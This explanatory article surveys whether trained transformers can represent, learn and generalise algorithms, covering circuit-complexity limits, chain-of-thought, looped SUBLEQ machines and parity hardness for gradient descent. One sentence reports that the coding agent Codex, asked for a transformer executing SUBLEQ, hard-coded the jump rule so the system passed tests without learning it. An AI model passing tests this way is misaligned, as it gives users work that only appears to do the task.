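# Can Standard Training Teach a Transformer to Run Any Algorithm?

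## What would it mean for a transformer to emulate an algorithm?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts which symbol comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by a series of definite steps, such as the column method for adding two numbers. Ordinarily a person writes the algorithm down and a computer follows it. A transformer instead gets its behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its predictions fit a body of examples. Whether training can produce a network that carries out an algorithm depends a good deal on what "carry out" and "training" mean.

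### How a transformer computes

The symbols are called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and often a single digit or bit in small experiments on algorithms. The network replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and usually adds a second vector, the position encoding, which marks the token's place in the sequence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) give the formulas. The network's adjustable numbers, its weights, turn the vector at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a position, attention uses that position's query q to give each position j a score sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function converts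 the scores into positive shares that sum to one, αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ), and attention returns the weighted average Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

One attention layer is enough to tell whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. Suppose the value at each position is the bit itself and all the attention scores are equal. Attention at the last position then returns the average of the bits. For the string 1101, the average is 3/4, which is more than a half, so the string has more ones than zeros. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses essentially this construction for the majority task.

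A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so every forward pass has the same number of sequential stages, however hard the problem is. The model can perform more stages by writing intermediate results as tokens, because each new token brings another forward pass. This written record of steps is called a trace, also known as a "chain of thought" or "scratchpad".

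Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on example sequences and measures the error at each position, normally as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the error and η is the step size. The program repeats this process many thousands of times. The error depends only on the network's predictions, not on the internal steps that produced them.

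### The same answers by different steps

A function assigns an output to each input. An algorithm is a procedure for computing that output, and one function can have many algorithms. The standard example in this field is parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. The string 1101 has three ones, so the answer is odd, or 1.

One method of computing parity scans the string from left to right with a single bit of memory that starts at 0 and flips at every 1. On 1101, the memory goes to 1, back to 0, stays at 0, and ends at 1. Another method counts the 1s, gets 3, and takes the remainder after division by 2, which is 1. A third method looks the string up in a table. The table has 16 rows for four-bit strings and more than a trillion for forty-bit strings, and no finite table covers strings of every length.

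All three methods give the same answer on every four-bit string, so testing on those strings can't distinguish them. Inside a transformer, they look different. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a programming language whose compiler converts programs into transformer weights, and implements both the scanning and the counting method in it. The scanning program passes the running bit along by one position per layer, so it needs N − 1 layers for N bits. The counting program needs one layer, in which attention gathers the number of ones and the feed-forward network maps that number to its remainder. If the training strings never contain more than twenty ones, the data don't determine what the counting method's feed-forward network should do with a count of twenty-one. The scanning rule, however, has only four cases (two values of the memory, two of the next bit), and short strings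 cover them all, provided the network finds the neighbouring bit by relative position.

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that there is no precise criterion for deciding whether two procedures are the same algorithm. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor takes remainders, and another subtracts repeatedly. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and the difference disappears on a machine so simple that repeated subtraction is the natural way to divide. So any claim that a network runs a particular algorithm assumes some level of detail at which to compare the steps.

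Even at a fixed level, the comparison is hard. The usual test overwrites a value inside the network and checks that the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the parity of two bits and found that two incompatible algorithms both passed this test perfectly. The network had six hidden neurons and no attention, so the experiment is better evidence about the test than about transformers, but it is a reason for caution whenever someone reports having found "the" algorithm in a network.

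### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a transformer can emulate an algorithm may mean any of the following.

1. Representability: some setting of the weights carries out the algorithm.
2. Learnability: training finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computation.
3. Length generalisation: the trained network stays correct on inputs or computations longer than any in its training.
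4. Universality: one trained network runs any program that a user places in its input.

To prove that a transformer can represent an algorithm, a theorist typically chooses the weights by hand and shows that they give the right answer on every input. The network's size must stay fixed as inputs get longer, because otherwise a bigger lookup table would always work. For parity, Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention and prove that one layer is never enough. With traces of unlimited length, a transformer can represent any computation.

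None of this shows that training will find those weights. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the error from a random starting point, and there may be no downhill path from there to a good setting. Researchers therefore usually study learnability by training several networks from different random starts and testing them on fresh inputs, though occasionally someone proves a theorem about gradient descent itself. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of networks trained on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy, and many of the "easy" predictions rested on handmade constructions. Parity, which several of the theories class as easy, was among the tasks that small transformers failed to learn. However, a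 failed run rules out only one training recipe, and another might work.

A transformer that scores well on random test inputs may still fail on others, because high accuracy shows only that errors are rare among inputs of that kind. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers with a restricted design that lets researchers extract the learned computation as readable Python code. Some of these programs scored perfectly on the sampled tests, but a formal verifier found inputs on which they failed.

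Testing length generalisation requires inputs beyond the training range. Altabaa and colleagues trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. A model can succeed at the trained lengths and still fail at longer ones, because many rules give the same answers on short inputs but different answers on long ones. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but fails on other valid inputs. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of a fixed length, usually 16 numbers, and varied only the random starting weights. Every network they compared reached perfect accuracy at that length. Some relied on both attention layers and sorted longer lists almost perfectly. In the rest, the second attention layer could be removed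 with no loss of accuracy at the training length, and these networks failed on longer lists. They also failed on short lists of consecutive integers, which random sampling almost never produces.

Tests can only cover inputs up to some finite length, so a guarantee for all lengths would take a proof about the particular weights that training found. The difficulty remains when a transformer writes out its steps as a trace. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that such a transformer may have unlimited power in theory and still not learn to write correct traces longer than those in its training.

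To run any algorithm, a transformer has to become an interpreter, which reads instructions and applies them to data. A network that has only learned to add numbers of any length cannot take in a program for multiplication. *Can You Train a Computer?*, by the machine-learning researcher dimitrisp, draws this contrast using SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a given place in the program if the result is zero or less. Given unlimited memory, that instruction is enough to write any program, so a network that executes it correctly in every memory state can run programs that were not in its training data. Good evidence of this ability would be success on whole programs of unfamiliar kinds, ideally ones that people wrote for a purpose, because random programs may resemble the training data too closely. The programs must also fit within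 the network's memory or input window. The trained SUBLEQ network has 32 memory cells. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer language, MicroPy, and an input window of 4,096 tokens.

### Algorithms in the weights and learning from the input

In all four claims, the weights hold the algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks in general as learning parameters that implement neural algorithms, which transform the input step by step. For example, a network trained on parity stores its parity procedure in its weights and receives only the string as input.

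In-context learning works differently. Suppose the input lists 1101 with the label 1, 0110 with the label 0 and 1000 with the label 1, followed by 0111 with no label. Nothing in the input names the task. If the network has trained on many different labelling rules, it may still give the right answer, and do so more reliably with more examples, without any change to its weights. The weights would then hold a procedure for learning, and the rule for this task would exist only in the temporary values the network computes from the input.

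The algorithm that trains a network is easy to confuse with the algorithm the network runs, because gradient descent can be either. It usually sets the network's weights, but dimitrisp describes earlier work with colleagues in which they chose a transformer's weights by hand so that the network itself performed gradient descent on data in its input. This shows that a transformer can represent gradient descent, but leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces a transformer that performs it. The distinctions between representing a procedure, learning it and generalising it therefore apply to learning algorithms such as gradient descent, as they do to parity.

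### What counts as standard training

Standard training, in the narrow sense, means starting with an ordinary transformer with random weights and adjusting all of them by gradient descent on prediction error, with no part of the algorithm built in by hand. Some systems clearly don't meet this definition. When dimitrisp asked the AI coding agent Codex for a transformer that executes SUBLEQ, the agent wrote the jump rule in ordinary code inside the forward pass. The system passed the tests, but it had not learned the rule through training. Most experiments are less clear-cut, and for these it helps to ask how much of the algorithm the experimenter supplied in advance.

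Step supervision gives the network a lot of help by training it on correct intermediate steps as well as final answers. When the steps are tokens in a trace, the error measure and the optimiser stay the same and only the examples change, but somebody must already know the algorithm to write them. This help can determine whether a transformer learns a task. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) contains a proof that gradient descent produces a one-layer transformer that solves parity, given training on the successive states of the scan. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers learned to say whether a given connection existed in a network of points when they received feedback on every connection, but not when they trained on the final answer alone. Shaw and colleagues went well beyond the narrow sense in some of their experiments, training only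 the feed-forward parts, on the internal values that their program prescribed, and letting the compiler set everything else.

Experimenters can also shape the data. A curriculum presents easier examples before harder ones, and dimitrisp's SUBLEQ network trained on one. Xu and colleagues wrote a sampler that deliberately produces situations that random MicroPy programs seldom reach. Experimenters can also reweight the loss so that some errors count more than others. A SUBLEQ step changes only 2 of the 33 positions in the sequence, so a network that copies its input gets about 94% of positions right. The training loss therefore weighted errors at the changed positions 100 times as heavily as errors elsewhere.

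Position encodings are harder to classify, since building nearly any transformer involves some choice about them. Choosing an encoding to suit the task counts as help. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine encodings at three network sizes and found none that generalised to longer inputs on all tasks. On one task, matching brackets nested to any depth, only one of the 27 configurations succeeded at full length, and only in one of five runs. That is a real success, but finding it took a search that someone training one network in the usual way would not have made.

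Finally, a transformer can run inside an external loop. Ordinary text generation is already such a loop, but it only appends tokens. The SUBLEQ system replaces the entire input with the network's output after each instruction. MicroPy uses PENCIL, a scheme in which outside code deletes the steps of a finished sub-computation and keeps its result, so the input grows with the memory a program needs rather than with its running time. The loop applies the same rule to every program, so it does not contain the program's algorithm, but it does handle some of the bookkeeping that an unaided transformer would have to do within its own trace.

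## Which algorithms can a transformer's weights represent?

A transformer can represent many more algorithms if it runs repeatedly than if it runs once. A single forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or hardware different problems need, have worked out fairly precisely which problems this limit rules out.

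### The limit on one forward pass

Transformers are usually compared with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³ for an input of n tokens.

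Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each of its values grows no faster than log n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that such results are usually proved by replacing each operation inside a layer with a small circuit and joining the circuits. Attention is the hardest operation to replace because it averages up to n numbers, but majority gates can do this in fixed depth. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount of depth, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input, so the whole circuit has fixed depth.

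Precision of about log n bits is just enough to record a position in the input or a sum over all positions. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, the transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a long input. It can then solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't solve even the majority task.

TC0 limits which functions a forward pass can compute, and a function may have a parallel algorithm even when the obvious method is sequential. For example, computing a string's parity by scanning it takes one step per bit, but majority gates can count all the ones at once, so parity is in TC0.

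For other tasks, nobody knows a parallel method of this kind. One such task is to work out the final order of five cups in a row, given a list of n rearrangements to apply in turn. There are only 120 possible orders, so a machine that stores the current one can finish in n steps. However, David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task, composing permutations of five objects, is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. (With four objects, the problem is in TC0.) Evaluating a Boolean formula, such as (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0), is equally hard, and *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) lists it among the tasks beyond constant-depth transformers. If a fixed-depth transformer could do either task at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most complexity theorists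 doubt. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes a similar conjecture about graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path links two points in a network.

These beliefs are unproven. As of August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was unknown whether TC0 even differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limits also concern exact answers on inputs of every length. A given transformer may handle every input up to some length, which depends on its depth.

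### Depth that grows with the input

The cup problem needs far fewer than n sequential steps if the network combines rearrangements in pairs. Merging neighbours reduces eight rearrangements to four in the first round, two in the second, and one in the third. An input of length n takes about log₂ n rounds.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer can do this for every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognise in one left-to-right reading, so both parity and the cup problem qualify. Their transformer uses the same weights for every input and repeats one block of layers about log n times. They also proved that logarithmic depth is enough for graph connectivity.

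Because the logarithm grows slowly, a network of modest fixed depth can handle large inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity for graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. Under the usual conjectures, gaining the same ability by making the network wider would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in n. So although the TC0 limit holds for any fixed depth, we can infer little from it about whether a large model can solve a connectivity problem of practical size. The limit matters more for algorithms with long chains of steps that nobody knows how to merge in pairs.

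### What a trace adds

A trace removes the fixed limit on sequential steps, because the model runs another forward pass for each token. To show how much this adds, theorists use the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. For any algorithm, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out, and a system that can simulate every Turing machine is called Turing complete.

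Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave an early proof that transformers are Turing complete. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes their transformer as having a one-layer encoder that reads the input and a three-layer decoder that simulates a Turing machine. The construction relies on two idealisations. Its attention is "hard", meaning it uses only the highest-scoring positions, and the network calculates with exact fractions of any length.

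A transformer can't overwrite its trace, so it has to reconstruct the tape from a history of changes. In these constructions, each step of the trace records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the move it made. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up the moves, finds the last step at which the head was in the same cell, and reads what the machine wrote there. Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, so the symbol is B.

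In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) adapted this idea to transformers without an encoder, the usual design for language models, and asked how much computational power each additional token adds. They proved that a trace of t tokens is enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can use roughly t² + n² steps to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t, so the trace can't give the transformer more power than that. The table gives the consequences, with the first row as Kolaitis and Sengupta report it.

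| Length of trace | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, including the cup problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

With no limit on the trace's length, the transformer can simulate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs. Even a trace of polynomial length can be very long. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, a trace of n³ tokens would take a billion forward passes.

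Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results use hard attention that averages over tied positions, and a slightly altered version of real transformers' normalisation step. The precision these results require also grows with the logarithm of the combined length of input and trace. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that in 2026 Jiang and colleagues extended Turing completeness to ordinary softmax attention, again with logarithmic precision.

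### A computer made of attention

Writing useful programs for a Turing machine takes a lot of work. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) instead built something closer to a real processor. They chose a transformer's weights so that it executes SUBLEQ, the one-instruction language introduced earlier. Each instruction gives three addresses, a, b and c. The transformer subtracts the number at a from the number at b, stores the result at b, and jumps to the instruction at c if the result is zero or negative. dimitrisp, who worked on this design, chose SUBLEQ because it has only one instruction to understand.

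The machine is a looped transformer, meaning its output becomes its next input. It has nine layers and two attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction.

The input is a row of columns, each of them a vector. Some columns hold data and others hold instructions. The scratchpad holds the values in use, including the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. A toy version with eight columns might look like this:

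| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | scratchpad | 0 | −1 | 5 | 3 | (3, 4, 7) | another instruction | (1, 2, 7) |

Every column outside the scratchpad contains its own address in binary, with −1 in place of 0. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so column 5 has the address (+1, −1, +1).

Suppose the program counter is at 5. Attention fetches the instruction by taking the dot product of the program counter with each column's address. The dot product is 3 if the two addresses match and at most 1 if they don't. The network multiplies these scores by a large constant before the softmax, so nearly all the attention goes to the best matches. The scratchpad also matches itself, so attention returns an average of the scratchpad's old contents and the contents of column 5. The feed-forward network then cancels the old contents, leaving the instruction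 (3, 4, 7).

The next layer uses the 3 and the 4 as addresses in the same way. One head copies the number 5 from column 3 into the scratchpad, and the other copies the number 3 from column 4.

The feed-forward networks now calculate 3 − 5. In four bits, 5 is 0101. Flipping the bits gives 1010, and adding 1 gives 1011, which stands for −5 in the signed notation that most computers use. Adding 3, or 0011, gives 1110, which stands for −2. Another attention step matches the address 4 and writes −2 over the 3 in column 4.

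To decide whether to jump, the network computes a flag that is 1 if the result is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. It does this with the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which is a standard part of feed-forward networks. If the result has N bits b₁ to b_N, each −1 or +1, with b_N as the sign bit, then

flag = ReLU(b_N) + ReLU(1 − N − Σbᵢ).

The first term is 1 for a negative number. The second is 1 only when every bit is −1, which is how the machine writes zero. If p⁺ is the address of the next column and p_c is the address c, the new program counter is

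2·ReLU(p⁺ − flag) + 2·ReLU(p_c − (1 − flag)) − 1,

applied to each entry separately. Here the flag is 1, so the first term vanishes and the rest reduces to p_c, which is column 7. If column 4 had held 7 instead of 3, the result would have been 2, the flag would have been 0, and the program counter would have moved to column 6.

Softmax never puts all the attention on one position, so each copy is slightly off. One layer rounds the entries back to their exact values so that small errors don't build up over a long program.

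On the next pass, the network fetches the instruction in column 7. It subtracts the 0 in column 1 from the −1 in column 2, gets −1, and jumps to column 7 again. Nothing changes from then on, and this is how a program halts.

The same weights run any SUBLEQ program that fits in the columns. A longer program needs more columns and slightly longer addresses to label them, but no more layers. A fixed number of columns provides a fixed amount of memory.

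*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) made the design more practical. It supports 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers and includes a compiler for a subset of C. One network of 4.7 million weights has room for a program of 928 instructions, and a smaller version runs a 284-instruction Sudoku solver. Eight layers are enough because Loom turns each operation into a subtraction with suitably prepared inputs, so a single arithmetic layer can perform them all.

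Unlike a language model, these machines overwrite their input, and every column can attend to every other, including later ones. Giannou and colleagues also caution that their way of setting the weights has nothing in common with how people train language models.

### Compilers and interpreters

A compiler can also turn a single program directly into weights. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match what attention does. For each position, a "select" command chooses which other positions to look at, and an "aggregate" command combines the values found there.

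Sorting takes two rounds of this. Given the list 7, 2, 5, each position first counts how many numbers are smaller than its own, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the numbers' places in the sorted list, starting from 0. Each output position then selects the number whose count equals its own place, and the result is 2, 5, 7.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that produces transformer weights from RASP programs. Its main use is in interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute, because a compiled network is one whose algorithm is already known. ALTA, which compiled the parity programs described earlier, adds loops to the language. (C-RASP, a relative of RASP based on counting, helps to predict which tasks transformers will generalise to longer inputs.)

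A successful compilation proves that some transformer can represent the program. But a compiled network usually grows with the size of its program, and each new program needs new weights. An interpreter such as the SUBLEQ machine avoids this by reading the program from its input.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used ALTA to build another kind of interpreter. Extra tokens at the start of the input hold a program for a Turing machine, and the rest of the weights simulate the machine running it. Because the transformer runs only once and writes no trace, its number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of steps the machine takes, and its context window in proportion to the length of the tape.

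In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) proved that a single transformer can reproduce any other with the same number of layers and attention heads by changing only its embedding, the table that turns input symbols into vectors. All its other weights stay fixed, and choosing them at random works with probability 1 if the vectors are long enough.

The difficulty is that, with two or more heads, the necessary length grows in proportion to Hᴸ, where H is the number of heads and L is the number of layers. For eight heads and twelve layers, Hᴸ is about 69 billion. Liu and colleagues also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that copies the target's attention patterns. Their theorem covers transformers without feed-forward networks. The algorithm is still needed, but it moves into the embedding, which has to encode all the target's weights. The fixed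 network also gains no computing power, because it only imitates transformers of its own depth.

### Precision and memory

Every proof of Turing completeness lets some resource grow without limit, and Bates identifies which one in each case. Suppose the Turing machine runs for t steps and uses s cells of tape. In the proofs by Pérez and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal, the precision grows with log t. Wei, Chen and Ma keep the precision fixed but let the vector length grow with log t. Li and Wang keep both precision and vector length fixed and let the context window grow with s, using about s tokens for each simulated step.

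Any real transformer has fixed precision, fixed width and a limited context window, so it has only finitely many possible configurations. Shaw and colleagues note that no real transformer can therefore be strictly universal. The same is true of a laptop, which also has finite memory. "Turing complete" describes an idealised family of transformers with as much memory and precision as each computation requires.

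Unlimited context alone doesn't make a fixed transformer universal. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that no single transformer with fixed precision, softmax attention and a common type of position encoding, which rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their position, can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a trace. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. As the sums get longer, the rounded position encodings start to repeat and the attention on individual tokens rounds down to zero, so eventually the network can't distinguish all the sums. This doesn't contradict Li and Wang, whose context window has to suit the memory needs of each computation.

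Qiao and colleagues show that even with unlimited precision, changing one earlier token in an input of length n can alter the output of an L-layer transformer by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which shrinks towards zero as the input grows. In arithmetic, changing one digit can change the answer completely, so no fixed transformer can get every such answer right while always preferring the correct token by some minimum margin. They leave open whether a fixed transformer could get every answer right without that margin or other assumptions.

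They then prove that an agent can be Turing complete even at fixed precision. Their agent consists of two transformers, an external memory and a few simple tools. In each cycle, one transformer determines whether to stop, the other computes the next step of the Turing machine, and a tool writes the result to memory. The precision depends on the number of states in the machine, not on the length of the input. The memory must still be unlimited, but it is now outside the transformers.

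Qiao and colleagues also tested language models on arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. At 30 operators, an agent that handled one operation at a time was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in a single response, depending on which of three models they used. This is useful evidence for working in small steps, but it's weak evidence for the theorem because an expression with 30 operators is short, and the failures they analysed for one of the models were mostly ordinary mistakes in arithmetic or the order of operations, along with answers cut off or in the wrong format.

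## Why can gradient descent miss an algorithm that the weights could hold?

For some algorithms, the gradient contains almost no information about the solution, even when every input has the same length. The best-understood example is a version of parity.

### A hidden subset of bits

In this version, the input has d bits, the label is the parity of a fixed subset of them, and the learner must find the subset from labelled examples. The table shows a three-bit example in which the label is the parity of the first two bits, along with three wrong guesses.

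| Input | Label (bits 1 and 2) | Bits 1 and 3 | Bit 3 alone | All three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every wrong guess matches the label on exactly four of the eight inputs. "All three bits" is only one bit away from the right subset and "bit 3 alone" shares no bits with it, yet both score 50%. Wrong guesses score 50% for any number of bits, because two parities disagree when the bits that belong to only one of their subsets include an odd number of ones, which happens on half of all inputs. So a learner that tries one subset after another can't use the score to tell whether it is getting closer to the right one.

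Gradient descent adjusts a blend of many possible rules at once, but it runs into the same difficulty. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a subset S is the product of its bits, χ_S(x). The average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) over all inputs is then zero whenever S and T differ. If f(x) is the network's output and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is

∇L = E[f∇f] − E[χ_S∇f],

where E means the average over all inputs. The subset affects only the second term, which measures how well ∇f lines up with the target. Because the parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions, and a vector of limited length can't line up with many perpendicular directions at once. Let H be the set of candidate subsets and F² the average squared length of ∇f. Averaged over the candidates, the squared length of the second term is at most F²/|H|. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers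 Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on this bound, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017.

If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate subsets. The part of the gradient that depends on the subset is then typically less than a billionth of F, so a tiny error in calculating the gradient is enough to hide it.

### What the lower bound assumes

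Michael Kearns proved a general form of this result for statistical-query learners. Such a learner can ask only for the average of some quantity over all examples, such as how often bit 3 equals the label, and the answer may be off by a small tolerance. He proved that no such learner can learn the parities efficiently, meaning with a number of queries and a precision that grow only polynomially with d. A gradient over the full data is also an average, so the theorem covers gradient descent with slightly inaccurate full-batch gradients, as *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The theorem holds even for networks that can represent every parity.

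These results require some error in the gradients, and Kim and Suzuki's version allows that error to be the worst possible one. The number of relevant bits must also grow with the input. If only three bits count, there are fewer than d³ candidates, which is manageable. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that noisy full-batch gradient descent can efficiently learn parities of k random bits if and only if k stays constant as d grows.

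The amount of data also matters. In a finite sample, two parities no longer agree exactly half the time, so the gradient contains some information about the right subset by chance. Kim and Suzuki could rule out learning within any polynomial number of steps only for exponentially large samples. For polynomial-size samples, they ruled out learning within a specific number of steps, which depends on the sample size and the error in the gradients.

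The bound also applies to a family of targets, not to each one individually, because a designer who knew the subset could start the network at the solution. Abbe and Sandon extend it to a single subset when the starting weights are random. These weights are drawn the same way for every position, so if training fails on a typical subset of a given size, it fails on any particular one. This argument doesn't apply to the parity of all the bits, since there is only one subset of that size.

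### Networks built to learn

The examples are enough to work out the hidden subset. Suppose it is again bits 1 and 2, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for bits that count and 0 for the rest. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the input 110 with label 0 gives s₁ + s₂ = 0, the input 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, and the input 001 with label 0 gives s₃ = 0. So s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, and it needs only about d examples. A full-batch gradient averages over the examples, which loses the separate equations.

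Training on one example at a time keeps the equations separate. Abbe and Sandon proved that a suitably built network of polynomial size, trained this way, can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, even with some noise in the gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives limits on the batch size. If the gradients are accurate to within ρ, the result holds for batches of fewer than 1/(8ρ) examples and fails for batches much larger than log(d)/ρ². When ρ is about 0.001, for example, it holds for batches of up to about a hundred examples and fails for batches of many millions.

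This doesn't settle the matter for ordinary transformers. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* that the starting weights of the network in the proof already encode the learning algorithm as a circuit, and training only runs that circuit on the examples. Someone has to build Gaussian elimination into the weights before training, and random starting weights would contain it only with exponentially small probability.

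Goel and colleagues designed a different network that discovers such an algorithm. It applies one small filter at every position and in every layer, so only a handful of weights need to be right, and repeated random starts will eventually find a good filter. They say the constants in their analysis are too large for the design to be practical. A transformer has far too many separate weights for random starts to succeed this way. Still, Abbe and Sandon's theorem means that any proof that gradient descent fails must rely on some restriction on the network, its starting weights or its gradients.

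### Sensitive functions and narrow solutions

The parity of all the bits needs a different explanation, because there is no subset to find. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the function's sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer, averaged over all inputs. With three bits, it is 3 for parity, 1.5 for majority and 1 for the function that returns the first bit. With n bits, it is n for parity, roughly √n for majority and 1 for the first bit.

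When attention averages over n positions, changing one bit shifts the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that shift until it reverses the answer. It can do this with very large weights or with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector and magnifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that the magnification needed for parity grows with input length, but they found no such growth on average for majority.

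A network that relies on so much magnification is fragile. Hahn and Rofin's main theorem concerns sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a tiny distance in a random direction. For sufficiently wide transformers with outputs of ±1, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n. That ratio shrinks to zero for majority but is 1 for parity, no matter how small the movement. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which gradient descent can easily miss.

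To test this, they trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed for majority and the first bit. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped at the moment the loss fell to zero.

In another experiment, transformers were trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions. Their predictions on the remaining inputs followed less sensitive functions than the true ones. So even when a transformer fits its training examples, it tends towards rules in which single bits matter less.

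This is good evidence about the shape of the loss, but it doesn't prove that training fails. The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs, and it covers only encoders (transformers in which every position can attend to every other). The successful runs also show that training can learn parity on 25-bit inputs.

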